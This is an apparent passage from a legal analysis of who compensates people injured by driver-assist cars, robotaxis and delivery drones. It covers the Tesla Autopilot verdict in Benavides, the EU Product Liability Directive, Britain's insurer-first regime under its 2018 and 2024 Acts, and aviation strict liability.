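The best-known American verdict in this area involved a car that needed a driver. On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, a set of features that keeps a car in its lane and at a chosen speed. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, Autopilot is a "Level 2" system, which assists a driver who must watch the road throughout.

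On that road Autopilot held the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a junction, and a Chevrolet Tahoe stood on the far side with two people beside it. According to the district court's summary of the evidence, the Tesla detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm about them and never applied its emergency brakes. It hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

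McGee immediately blamed himself, telling the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. "I trusted the technology too much," he told the jury, as Condon (2025) reported in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*.

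Benavides's estate and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. Their two main experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, focused on what Tesla had allowed McGee to do. The owner's manual said Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, was intended only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had triggered 23 "strikeouts", in which the system shut itself off because he was not paying attention. He could restore it by pulling over, putting the car in park and then shifting back into drive. When he crashed, he was one warning away from another strikeout.

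The experts were less sure why the car had not braked. Cummings could not tell whether the emergency braking had failed or Autopilot had suppressed it, because the systems depended on each other in ways she could not see from outside. Tesla's expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the same model year to show that no car would have avoided the crash. The judge, Beth Bloom, excluded his daytime tests at 25 mph as too unlike the accident, but admitted his night tests with a Tahoe parked side-on. She made these rulings four years into the lawsuit, in a 98-page order that decided only which claims and experts the jury would hear.

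Bloom let the design and warning claims go to trial. She held that an accident can have more than one legal cause, and that a jury could find that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to stop paying attention. She also rejected Tesla's argument that the danger was obvious. Everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous, but drivers might not know the danger of relying on a system called Autopilot, which Tesla's chief executive had described as safer than a human driver.

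The plaintiffs could point to ordinary design choices, such as where Autopilot would switch on and how it checked that the driver was paying attention, without explaining how a neural network had interpreted the scene. Victims of a driverless car will not have that advantage. A robotaxi has no driver to monitor or mislead, and when it hits someone on a road it was designed for, the victim may have to show what was wrong with the driving itself.

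### What the jury awarded

In August 2025 the jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, and found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share came to $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

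The victims' status as bystanders mattered a great deal. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most earlier fatal Autopilot crashes, the person killed was the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent to blame would have collected nothing. Benavides and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so no fault of theirs reduced their award.

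They still could not make Tesla pay McGee's share. Florida has largely abolished the rule that lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, so McGee, a private motorist who had already settled, was responsible for about $86 million of the compensatory damages. Few motorists have that much money. If the punitive award is overturned on appeal, most of the loss the jury found will probably go unpaid.

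The punitive award also determines how strongly a verdict like this encourages safety. In the previous section's example, a strictly liable developer took precautions only if it expected to pay for more than 60 percent of the harm. The table shows what Tesla would pay if the compensatory award stands, under the main outcomes that it and its supporters have proposed.

| Punitive damages | Tesla's total payment | Share of the $129 million loss |
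|---|---|---|
| $200 million, as awarded | $243 million | 188% |
| Three times Tesla's compensatory share | $170 million | 132% |
| Equal to Tesla's compensatory share | $85 million | 66% |
| None | $43 million | 33% |

Before legal costs, only the last outcome would leave Tesla better off than accepting the $60 million offer. A payment above 100 percent is not necessarily excessive as a deterrent, because Tesla pays nothing for many other crashes. Polinsky and Shavell reason that extra damages make sense when a defendant had a good chance of escaping liability. The history of the crash data is some evidence that Tesla had such a chance. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations.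 Tesla has called its failure to produce the data earlier a mistake.

### The appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that no car in 2019 would have prevented it, and that manufacturers do not insure the public against reckless drivers. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

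In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the business federation and its allies dispute the need for three features that the plaintiffs said were missing: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. They argue that none was standard in 2019, so ordinary consumers would not have expected them. They add that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms, and perhaps collisions with the car behind. They also warn that if adding one safety feature exposes a maker to liability for leaving out others, makers will add fewer.

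The argument is strong for the braking, because the plaintiffs named no 2019 car that would have stopped in those conditions, and McGee had his foot on the accelerator. It is much weaker for blocking the system on unsuitable roads. The plaintiffs' experts testified that General Motors already restricted Super Cruise in this way, and in 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers. The risk-utility test is whether a better design was reasonable, and a competitor's working product is good evidence that it was, even if most of the industry had not adopted that design.

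Causation is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, that drivers of ordinary cars also run that stop sign, and that they had no study showing that Autopilot users reach for dropped objects more often. The plaintiffs answered that makers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that federal investigators had found that Autopilot's weak controls let drivers stop paying attention. The standard on appeal favours the plaintiffs, because the court asks only whether a reasonable jury could have accepted their account.

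The punitive award looks less secure. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, notes that Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of negligence gross enough to be comparable to manslaughter. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another fatal Autopilot case, partly because the system met industry standards. The foundation says the facts of the two cases are materially similar. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the whole verdict reversed or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

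Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the terms are confidential, and that in June Tesla had also settled a case over a pedestrian killed by a car using its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). Settlements pay victims sooner, but they leave no ruling on what counts as a defect, so the next victim has to argue that question again.

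### Who is the driver?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how the human operator protects the technology and its maker by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

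McGee only partly fits the description, because he was speeding and could have stopped. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona is a better example. She was watching her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and the company kept the Volvo's own emergency braking off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The danger for bystanders is that blame moves from the company to an individual who lacks the money to compensate them.

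Carmakers influence who is blamed for a crash by defining who is driving. In the manual for McGee's car, Tesla instructed the driver to hold the wheel and always be ready to act, and it relied on those instructions in court. It gives drivers the same role when they use Full Self-Driving in their own cars, where it labels the system "Supervised". In its own robotaxis, Tesla is both the manufacturer and the operator, and it cannot blame a driver once nobody is on board to supervise.

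Mercedes-Benz took a different position with Drive Pilot, which Nevada and California approved in 2023. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away while the car drives itself but must take over when asked. It operates in highway traffic at up to 40 mph. Company representatives said that Mercedes would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while it was in control. That promise does not cover a driver who ignores the request to take over, and a company's public statement may not give an injured pedestrian the right to enforce it in court.

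Waymo runs its service itself, with no driver in the car. A pedestrian can therefore sue it for negligence as the operator and under product liability for defects in the software. Waymo's terms of service bind the passengers who accept them but cannot take away the rights of a pedestrian who never agreed to them. Being the sole driver does not oblige Waymo to pay for every injury, however. In the blameless version of the Santa Monica accident, it could still argue that it drove with reasonable care and that its software had no defect.

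### Losing the permit

A company can lose far more from a crash than it pays to the victim. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

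Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. It later paid $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a report that left out the dragging. The other consequences were far larger. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

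The crash does not explain all of that, since General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. Still, the threat of suspension gives a developer a reason to protect pedestrians even when damages are modest. But the incentive is erratic, because much of California's complaint concerned what Cruise had disclosed, and a company that injured the same number of people in less shocking ways might have kept its permit. A suspension also doesn't compensate the victim.

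### Simpler rules for makers

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that courts judge self-driving software by its overall record. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so the fleet's driving can show how safe the design is, whereas a human driver's mistake is particular to that driver. If testing before sale showed that the cars crashed at most half as often as human drivers, courts would treat the design as reasonably safe. The maker would also have to tell buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing what the car costs to insure.

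The maker would stay strictly liable for malfunctions, such as a programming error that stops the software from working as intended, and for hacking, with some limits. It would also be liable if it had put its customers' safety ahead of bystanders'. But a crash would not make the design defective if the software was working properly and failed to avoid someone. Geistfeld suggested that federal regulators adopt these requirements, so that makers would face one standard nationwide.

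This would save victims and makers the expense of arguing about alternative designs after every crash, but it would disadvantage bystanders. Suppose human drivers would have seriously injured ten people over the 50 million miles in which the example fleet injures five. The fleet would just pass the threshold, and all five victims would probably lose a claim about its design, including the two whose injuries a cheap software change would have prevented. A developer past the threshold would also have less to gain in court from making its cars four times as safe as a human driver. Lower insurance costs might still give it a reason to do so, depending on how closely insurers follow each model's record.

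Regulators could instead require a robotaxi company to accept liability as a condition of its permit. A pedestrian would then have to prove only that the car caused the injury and how much harm it did. The company could settle any reimbursement from suppliers afterwards, through its contracts. The permit would need to define causation carefully, so that the company isn't liable when another driver pushes its stationary robotaxi into a pedestrian. It could also reduce payments to adults who behaved recklessly. Even with those limits, the company would have to compensate the girl in Santa Monica for her injury.

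Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor gave the main reason for caution in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012). Self-driving cars could reduce total injuries while shifting liability for the remaining ones from many drivers to a few manufacturers. For example, if replacing human drivers cut injuries from ten to five, a manufacturer that had paid for hardly any of the ten might have to pay for all five. If it kept the cars off the market in response, ten people would be injured instead of five.

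The size of this effect depends on whether the manufacturer can recover the cost through its prices. At $1 million per injury, the five injuries cost $5 million, or 10 cents a mile. Riders might well pay that, particularly since people who give up driving no longer pay for motor insurance. The concern is more serious for a new company that cannot yet estimate its risks, or when one jury can add $200 million. This concern gives some support to predictable damages or a limit on punitive awards, but much less to leaving pedestrians to pay for their own injuries. If human drivers pay only when negligent, strict liability for robotaxis alone would still put the safer vehicles at a disadvantage, as the earlier comparison of the two rules showed.

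### Federal bills and state claims

Marchant and Lindor also considered whether federal law should override state lawsuits. Under the existing vehicle-safety statute, a maker that complies with a federal standard can still be liable under state tort law. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. A federal rule that deliberately gave makers a similar choice about driving software could also block claims.

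In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own rules for the design and performance of automated cars while preserving tort claims. The Senate never voted on its companion, the AV START Act. Both bills died, and members of Congress have since introduced successors. For a pedestrian, a bill's wording on tort claims matters more than its wording on state regulation, because a bill can end California's power to set design rules and still let an injured person sue.

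States can restrict claims against the makers of self-driving cars. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### The European directive

The European Union still requires an injured person to prove a defect but has made this easier. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies through national laws to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

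The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or separately, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A maker can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from an update under the maker's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

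A victim must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.

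Another presumption addresses the difficulty Cummings had explaining why the Tesla did not brake. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or link, and the maker has to prove otherwise. Judges will have to decide what counts as "excessively difficult", and that may determine the outcome of early cases.

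The directive also treats shared blame differently, because a third party's contribution to the accident does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. If a European court found Autopilot defective on the facts of *Benavides*, it would hold Tesla liable for the whole compensatory loss, and Tesla could then seek McGee's share from him. The victims' compensation would not depend on whether McGee could pay. However, European courts would almost certainly value the loss at far less than $129 million, and most do not award punitive damages.

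If the vehicle had no defect, the maker can rebut the presumptions and owe the pedestrian nothing under the directive. National law might still give the pedestrian a claim against the vehicle's keeper.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data not used for work. It excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for work. If a robotaxi wrecks a delivery company's van or causes a café to lose a morning's trade, the business has to claim under national law.

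In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, to help people suing under national negligence rules. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. Someone who loses only money because of a badly run AI system therefore gets no help from either directive and must prove fault and causation under their own country's rules.

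## What changes when an insurer must pay the victim first?

In Britain, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car will not have to prove that the car was defective. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the car's insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from anyone else responsible, including the manufacturer. This part of the Act came into force in April 2021, but no cars yet qualify. The law firm CMS expects a second statute, passed in 2024, to take full effect in the second half of 2027, when the government can start authorising self-driving cars.

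### The pedestrian's claim

Suppose a collision like the one in Santa Monica happens outside a school in Leeds in 2028. The car belongs to a local family, its owner is reading a book inside, and the girl it hits breaks her leg. Section 2 makes the insurer liable if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place and someone suffers damage as a result.

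The girl's parents must show that the car was driving itself, that it caused the accident and that she was hurt. They don't have to show that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The legal scholar James Goudkamp notes in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that the liability is strict even though section 2 does not expressly say so.

The insurer could still argue that the girl alone caused the accident by running into the road. The Act covers accidents that the car only partly caused, but it does not define "caused", and no case has yet come before a court. If hitting her counts as causing the accident, the insurer must pay her even if the car drove perfectly. If a court instead asks whether the car's driving contributed, the two sides will again argue about fault, this time as part of causation. The first reading fits the Act better, because Parliament wanted to spare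 victims a long legal fight.

The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. If a court found an adult 25 percent responsible for stepping into the road while looking at a phone, the insurer would pay £75,000 of a £100,000 loss. Courts expect less care from a nine-year-old.

The Act makes this reduction hard to calculate. A court normally compares the victim's fault with the defendant's, but an insurer has done nothing wrong. Section 6 therefore treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault. Under section 3, the court must make the same reduction as if the victim had sued somebody else, but the section does not specify who. Goudkamp calls this a serious defect and suggests that the court might imagine a human who drove as the car did. But if that driver would not have been at fault, the comparison would put all the fault on the victim. Goudkamp's alternative is to consider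 only how far the victim fell short of reasonable care. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, agreed that the provisions were complex but did not think it a priority to change them before any cases had arisen.

The definition of "driving itself" leaves a bigger gap. The car must be in a mode in which nobody controls it or needs to monitor it. Suppose the owner in Leeds had been required to watch the road, and did, but the software failed too suddenly for her to react. The girl would have no claim under the Act, and none against the owner, who was not at fault. The girl would have to sue the manufacturer and prove a defect. Goudkamp thinks this result makes no sense, and the 2024 statute uses a similar definition.

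The gap already matters in London, where Uber and the British self-driving company Wayve have launched a supervised taxi service, according to Wilson (2026) in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi*. If the supervisor has to watch the road, a pedestrian hit by one of these taxis must rely on a claim in negligence or product liability.

Section 2 covers death, injury and property damage, but not purely financial loss. It sets no limit on payments for injuries. Goudkamp gives the limit for property damage as £1.2 million per accident.

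### People hit by ordinary cars

Goudkamp's main objection is that the Act treats similar victims differently. A pedestrian hit by a human driver must prove that the driver was careless, while one hit by a self-driving car need not, and which kind of car hits someone is a matter of luck. Likewise, a stranger who suffers mental harm from seeing a human driver kill a pedestrian has no claim against the driver, but apparently could claim if the car was driving itself. Goudkamp asks why compensation should depend on the type of car and not, for instance, on how badly the victim needs the money.

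One reply is that the inequality will fade as self-driving cars replace ordinary ones. Goudkamp accepts this but expects it to take decades. He also suggests that the inequality may be smaller than it looks, because British courts demand so much of motorists that liability for ordinary crashes is already close to strict. They hold even learners to the standard of a competent driver.

Parliament passed the Act because a driverless car leaves the victim with no driver to sue. The victim might have to work out which company in a corporate group was responsible, and then collect from it abroad. That justifies a claim against the insurer, but it doesn't fully justify strict liability, because Parliament could have made the insurer pay only when a human driver would have been at fault. Strict liability avoids arguments about what a human would have done. The government also considered having all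 injured people claim on their own insurance, whichever kind of car hit them, but rejected this as too disruptive and costly.

Germany largely avoids the problem by making the keeper of any car strictly liable. The keeper is roughly the person or firm that runs the car and pays for its upkeep. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the keeper escapes liability only for an extraordinary outside event, which does not normally include a technical fault. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. A girl hit in Leipzig would therefore have the same basic claim whether a human was driving, software was driving or a human was supposed to be monitoring the software.

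German law caps the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million for automated driving, twice the cap for conventional driving. This inequality affects only catastrophic accidents. The German rule also avoids the problem, raised earlier, of making the operator of a safer robotaxi pay for blameless accidents when human drivers do not.

Japan makes a car's keeper, meaning whoever runs it for their own benefit, liable for deaths and injuries unless the keeper can prove that both keeper and driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect or malfunction. A government panel decided in 2018 to keep this rule for automated cars, with insurers able to claim against manufacturers afterwards. In the blameless version of the accident, the keeper would have to prove that the girl or someone else was at fault, which is much harder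 than proving only that the car drove well.

### From the insurer to the final payer

Once a judgment, an arbitration award or a binding settlement has fixed what the British insurer owes, section 5 lets it claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim. The insurer has two years to do so. If it recovers more than it paid, the extra money goes to the victim.

The insurer gets no better claim than the girl would have had. To recover from the manufacturer, it must prove negligence or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The 2018 Act therefore leaves the insurer, rather than the victim, with the difficulty and expense of proving a defect. If there was no defect and nobody was careless, the insurer has nobody to claim from.

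A policy may exclude the owner's own injuries if the accident resulted from software changes that the policy prohibited, or from the owner's failure to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. The insurer can't use either exclusion against the girl. It must pay her in full and can then recover the money from the owner, as far as the policy allows.

| What happened in Leeds | Who pays the girl first | Who may finally pay |
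|---|---|---|
| The software was defective | The car's insurer | The manufacturer, if the insurer proves the defect |
| Another driver was also careless | The car's insurer | The other driver's insurer |
| The owner ignored a safety-critical update | The car's insurer | The owner, if the policy allows it |
| The car had no defect and nobody was careless | The car's insurer | The car's insurer, which can raise premiums |
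| The software failed while the owner was properly monitoring it | Nobody under the 2018 Act | The family, unless it proves a defect |

### What the 2024 Act adds

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer. This company answers to regulators for how the car drives and has general responsibility for keeping it able to drive safely and legally. If nobody inside the car is in charge of it, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and respond to problems. Both companies must be of good repute and in good financial standing.

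Neither role gives the girl an automatic claim against the company. But regulators can fine it or order it to put things right, and they can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. They can do this whether or not an insurer wins a lawsuit. Cruise's losses in California showed that the threat of such penalties can matter more to a developer than damages.

To be authorised, a car must be acceptably safe. The Act requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will improve road safety overall. A government consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes to require that level of safety and no more. It argues that a careful and competent driver is already safer than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also says that nobody has defined a higher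 standard, and that adding to the planned international rules would delay cars that could save lives.

When the previous government proposed the same standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. In 2025, some respondents to a further call for evidence said the standard was too low for machines. The latest consultation closed on September 9, 2026.

The consultation accepts that self-driving cars will still have some collisions. The safety standard could make it harder for insurers to recover what they pay for those collisions. A product is defective under the 1987 Act if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. A manufacturer will probably argue that people are entitled to expect the standard of a careful and competent driver, and that its authorised car met it. A court may give authorisation considerable weight, though it is not a defence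 in itself, since a car can pass its tests and still fail on the road.

### Who gets the crash data

Insurers now rely heavily on what drivers tell them about a crash. The owner in Leeds was reading, so her insurer will need records from the car. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence that closed in March 2026, describes what cars are likely to record. A simple log would show when the car started and stopped driving itself, when a human braked or steered, and when the car detected a collision. After a crash, the car would also keep sensor data and its software's braking and steering commands.

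The Law Commissions recommended requiring companies that hold this data to share it with insurers when needed to decide a claim fairly. The 2024 Act allows the government to impose such a duty but does not impose one itself. The Department for Transport says it will consider using this power. Without such a duty, insurers will have to negotiate access with manufacturers and customers. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* calls this a pivotal unresolved issue. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, the government had not formally responded to the evidence as of summer 2026.

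Even a duty to share data might do more to help victims than to help insurers recover their money from manufacturers. The simple log is enough to show that the car was driving itself, which helps the insurer decide quickly whether to pay the girl. To prove a defect, the insurer may need the sensor data, earlier versions of the software and the manufacturer's test results. The Department for Transport reports that manufacturers generally support sharing data to establish liability but want to disclose only what that purpose requires.

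In its submission *Call for Evidence*, DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that acts for insurers, backs a duty to share data in a standard form. It expects the main obstacles to be companies' ownership of the data and the special tools needed to read it. Another law firm, Keoghs, asks in its article *Autonomous Vehicles Policy* who should bear the burden of proof when data is missing or withheld. The new EU directive's presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence does not bind Britain.

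The Law Commissions proposed that companies keep the data for 39 months, which covers the three years that an injured person normally has to sue, plus three months to retrieve the records. But the insurer's two years to claim against the manufacturer start only after it has settled with the victim. If a victim sued just before the deadline and settled a year later, the manufacturer could have deleted the data before the insurer was able to claim. In England, a child's three years start when she turns 18, so she could sue until she was 21, and the data might be gone years before then. Insurers can reduce this problem by asking for the data as soon as they hear of a crash, but this depends on someone reporting the crash to them.

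### When recourse is worth the money

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lawsuit over the car's software would cost the insurer and the manufacturer £150,000 each, and that the loser pays both sides' costs, which is roughly the English rule. If the insurer has a 30 percent chance of proving a defect, it has a 70 percent chance of losing £300,000, so it should sue only if it has paid the victim more than £700,000. If better data raised its chance of winning to 70 percent, it would be worth suing over any payment above about £129,000. The payment for a broken leg would probably fall below both thresholds.

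Insurers have an advantage over individual victims because they see many claims. If the same software fault caused 50 injuries costing £40,000 each, an insurer that covered all 50 could use the same experts to pursue the full £2 million. That is less likely if the cars are spread among a dozen insurers that don't compare their claims.

Goudkamp expects insurers to mainly pursue other drivers, because those drivers have British insurers who can pay. He describes product liability claims in Britain as expensive and notoriously unsuccessful. It is also unclear whether software counts as a product under the 1987 Act. If the manufacturer is abroad and the insurer doesn't recover its money, people who buy motor insurance in Britain pay for the manufacturer's mistake.

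The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that in Germany, too, insurers' claims against manufacturers are often slow and often fail, because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. This finding summarizes legal commentary rather than a count of cases, and German insurers have had few automated cars to learn from. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering systems that let the driver look away from the road, citing high costs and low demand.

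Recourse can still make a developer careful even if it doesn't always succeed. In the earlier example, a developer that was liable only when careless took precautions if it expected to pay more than 30 percent of the harm. The same threshold applies to recourse if leaving out the precautions would count as a defect and taking them would end the developer's liability. But if insurers sued only over the largest injuries, and those made up half of the total loss, they would have to recover more than 60 percent of what they paid in those cases to exceed the threshold.

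Insurers and manufacturers could save legal costs by agreeing in advance how to divide claims. British motor insurers once had "knock-for-knock" agreements, under which each paid for damage to its own customer's car regardless of fault. Under a similar agreement here, the insurer, not the developer, would pay the whole cost of the girl's injury.

In the same example, an agreement that made the developer pay 40 percent of every claim would not be enough to encourage precautions. A developer that pays whether or not it was careful saves money by taking precautions only if its share exceeds 60 percent. Lawsuits that recovered 40 percent would be enough if only careless developers had to pay. A fixed share, however, also rewards precautions that a court could not see.

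The insurer's right to recover payouts from the developer matters little when the developer runs its own fleet, as Waymo does, because the developer buys the insurance and its accidents can affect its premiums directly. The Department for Transport expects that fleet operators in Britain will usually arrange the insurance, and some of them will also be the authorised self-driving entity.

Premiums could also put pressure on the makers of privately owned cars. If insurers charged less to cover a safer model, buyers would have a reason to choose it, and its developer would gain even if no insurer sued. To set such prices, insurers would need to know how each model and software version performs. They have asked for data that would help, but the government has not decided whether manufacturers must provide it.

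## Who pays when a delivery drone falls on someone?

In 1920, Britain made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault, almost a century before it gave people hit by self-driving cars a similar claim. In much of the United States, someone hit by a falling delivery drone must still prove that a company was careless. Even if they prove it, the federal minimum insurance for their injuries is usually only $75,000.

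### Why aviation began with strict liability

In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), Guille's balloon came down in Swan's garden in New York, and a crowd broke through the fence to reach him, trampling the vegetables and flowers. The crowd did most of the damage, but the court made Guille pay for all of it because a balloonist can't choose where to land and should expect a descent to draw people.

The case for strict liability is stronger for people under a flight path than for pedestrians. A pedestrian can use a crossing, but someone asleep in bed can't take any useful precaution, so a promise of full compensation can't make them careless. They also gain nothing from the flight, and after a crash the operator holds most of the evidence.

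The Air Navigation Act 1920 stopped landowners from suing over flights at a reasonable height, and in return gave them a claim for damage caused by anything that fell. Section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 keeps this arrangement. A victim only has to show that an aircraft, or something falling from one, caused the damage. The owner can argue that the victim's negligence contributed. If someone else was to blame, the owner pays the victim first and can then claim the money back from that party. If the owner has hired the aircraft out for more than 14 days without a crew, the hirer is liable instead. The section sets no cap on liability, and nothing in its wording requires anyone to be on board.

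The Rome Convention of 1952 made aircraft operators strictly liable for damage done in one member country by an aircraft registered in another. To protect a young industry, it also capped payments according to the aircraft's weight. For the lightest class, up to 1,000 kg, the cap was 500,000 gold francs for the whole accident, or about $33,000 at the official gold price of the time. No injured person could receive more than that amount, however heavy the aircraft. Victims bore any loss above the cap, even if the operator was rich, unless someone had caused the damage deliberately.

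Neither Britain nor the United States joined the convention. A replacement signed in 2009 would raise the limit for aircraft of up to 500 kg to roughly $1 million, and would apply that limit only if the operator proved it had not been negligent. Too few countries have ratified that treaty for it to take effect.

### The American move to negligence

More than 20 American states began much as Britain had, by adopting a 1922 model law that made aircraft owners absolutely liable for injuries on the ground. Most later repealed it or replaced it with ordinary negligence rules as flying became safer and more familiar. A few, including New Jersey, Delaware and Minnesota, kept strict liability.

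The Washington Supreme Court explained the change in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987). A small plane had lost power over Seattle and crashed into Douglas Crosby's garage. The court held that Crosby had to prove negligence, because flying was now common and not unusually dangerous with proper care. According to the dissent, the loss should fall on those who chose to fly, since a homeowner could do nothing to prevent it.

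The dissent has the better argument. Shavell's objection to exempting common activities from strict liability applies here too. Flying does not become less dangerous to the people below just because many others do it. A low accident rate is more relevant, but it also means that careful operators would almost never have to pay damages under strict liability.

Negligence law gives ground victims some help. Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, reasoning that aircraft do not normally fall on houses unless someone has been careless. That inference is easier to draw when a drone falls from a clear sky than when it has hit an obstacle that appeared within the past hour.

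### Amazon's crashes

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs roughly 80 pounds and carries parcels of up to five pounds. If one fell from 200 feet, it would hit the ground at about 75 mph, ignoring air resistance.

On October 1, 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), a copy of the federal investigators' factual report on an independent website, describes the first collision. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day, including at about 6:58 that morning. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. Its tip was about 197 feet above the ground, and the drone's planned route was at about 200 feet. At 9:49 the drone struck the boom, fell, threw out its battery and caught fire. The second drone hit the crane at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports'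 *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

Investigators recorded no injuries, although police told Newsio that one person had been checked for possible smoke inhalation. Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and said they would resume the day after that. The factual report does not give a probable cause.

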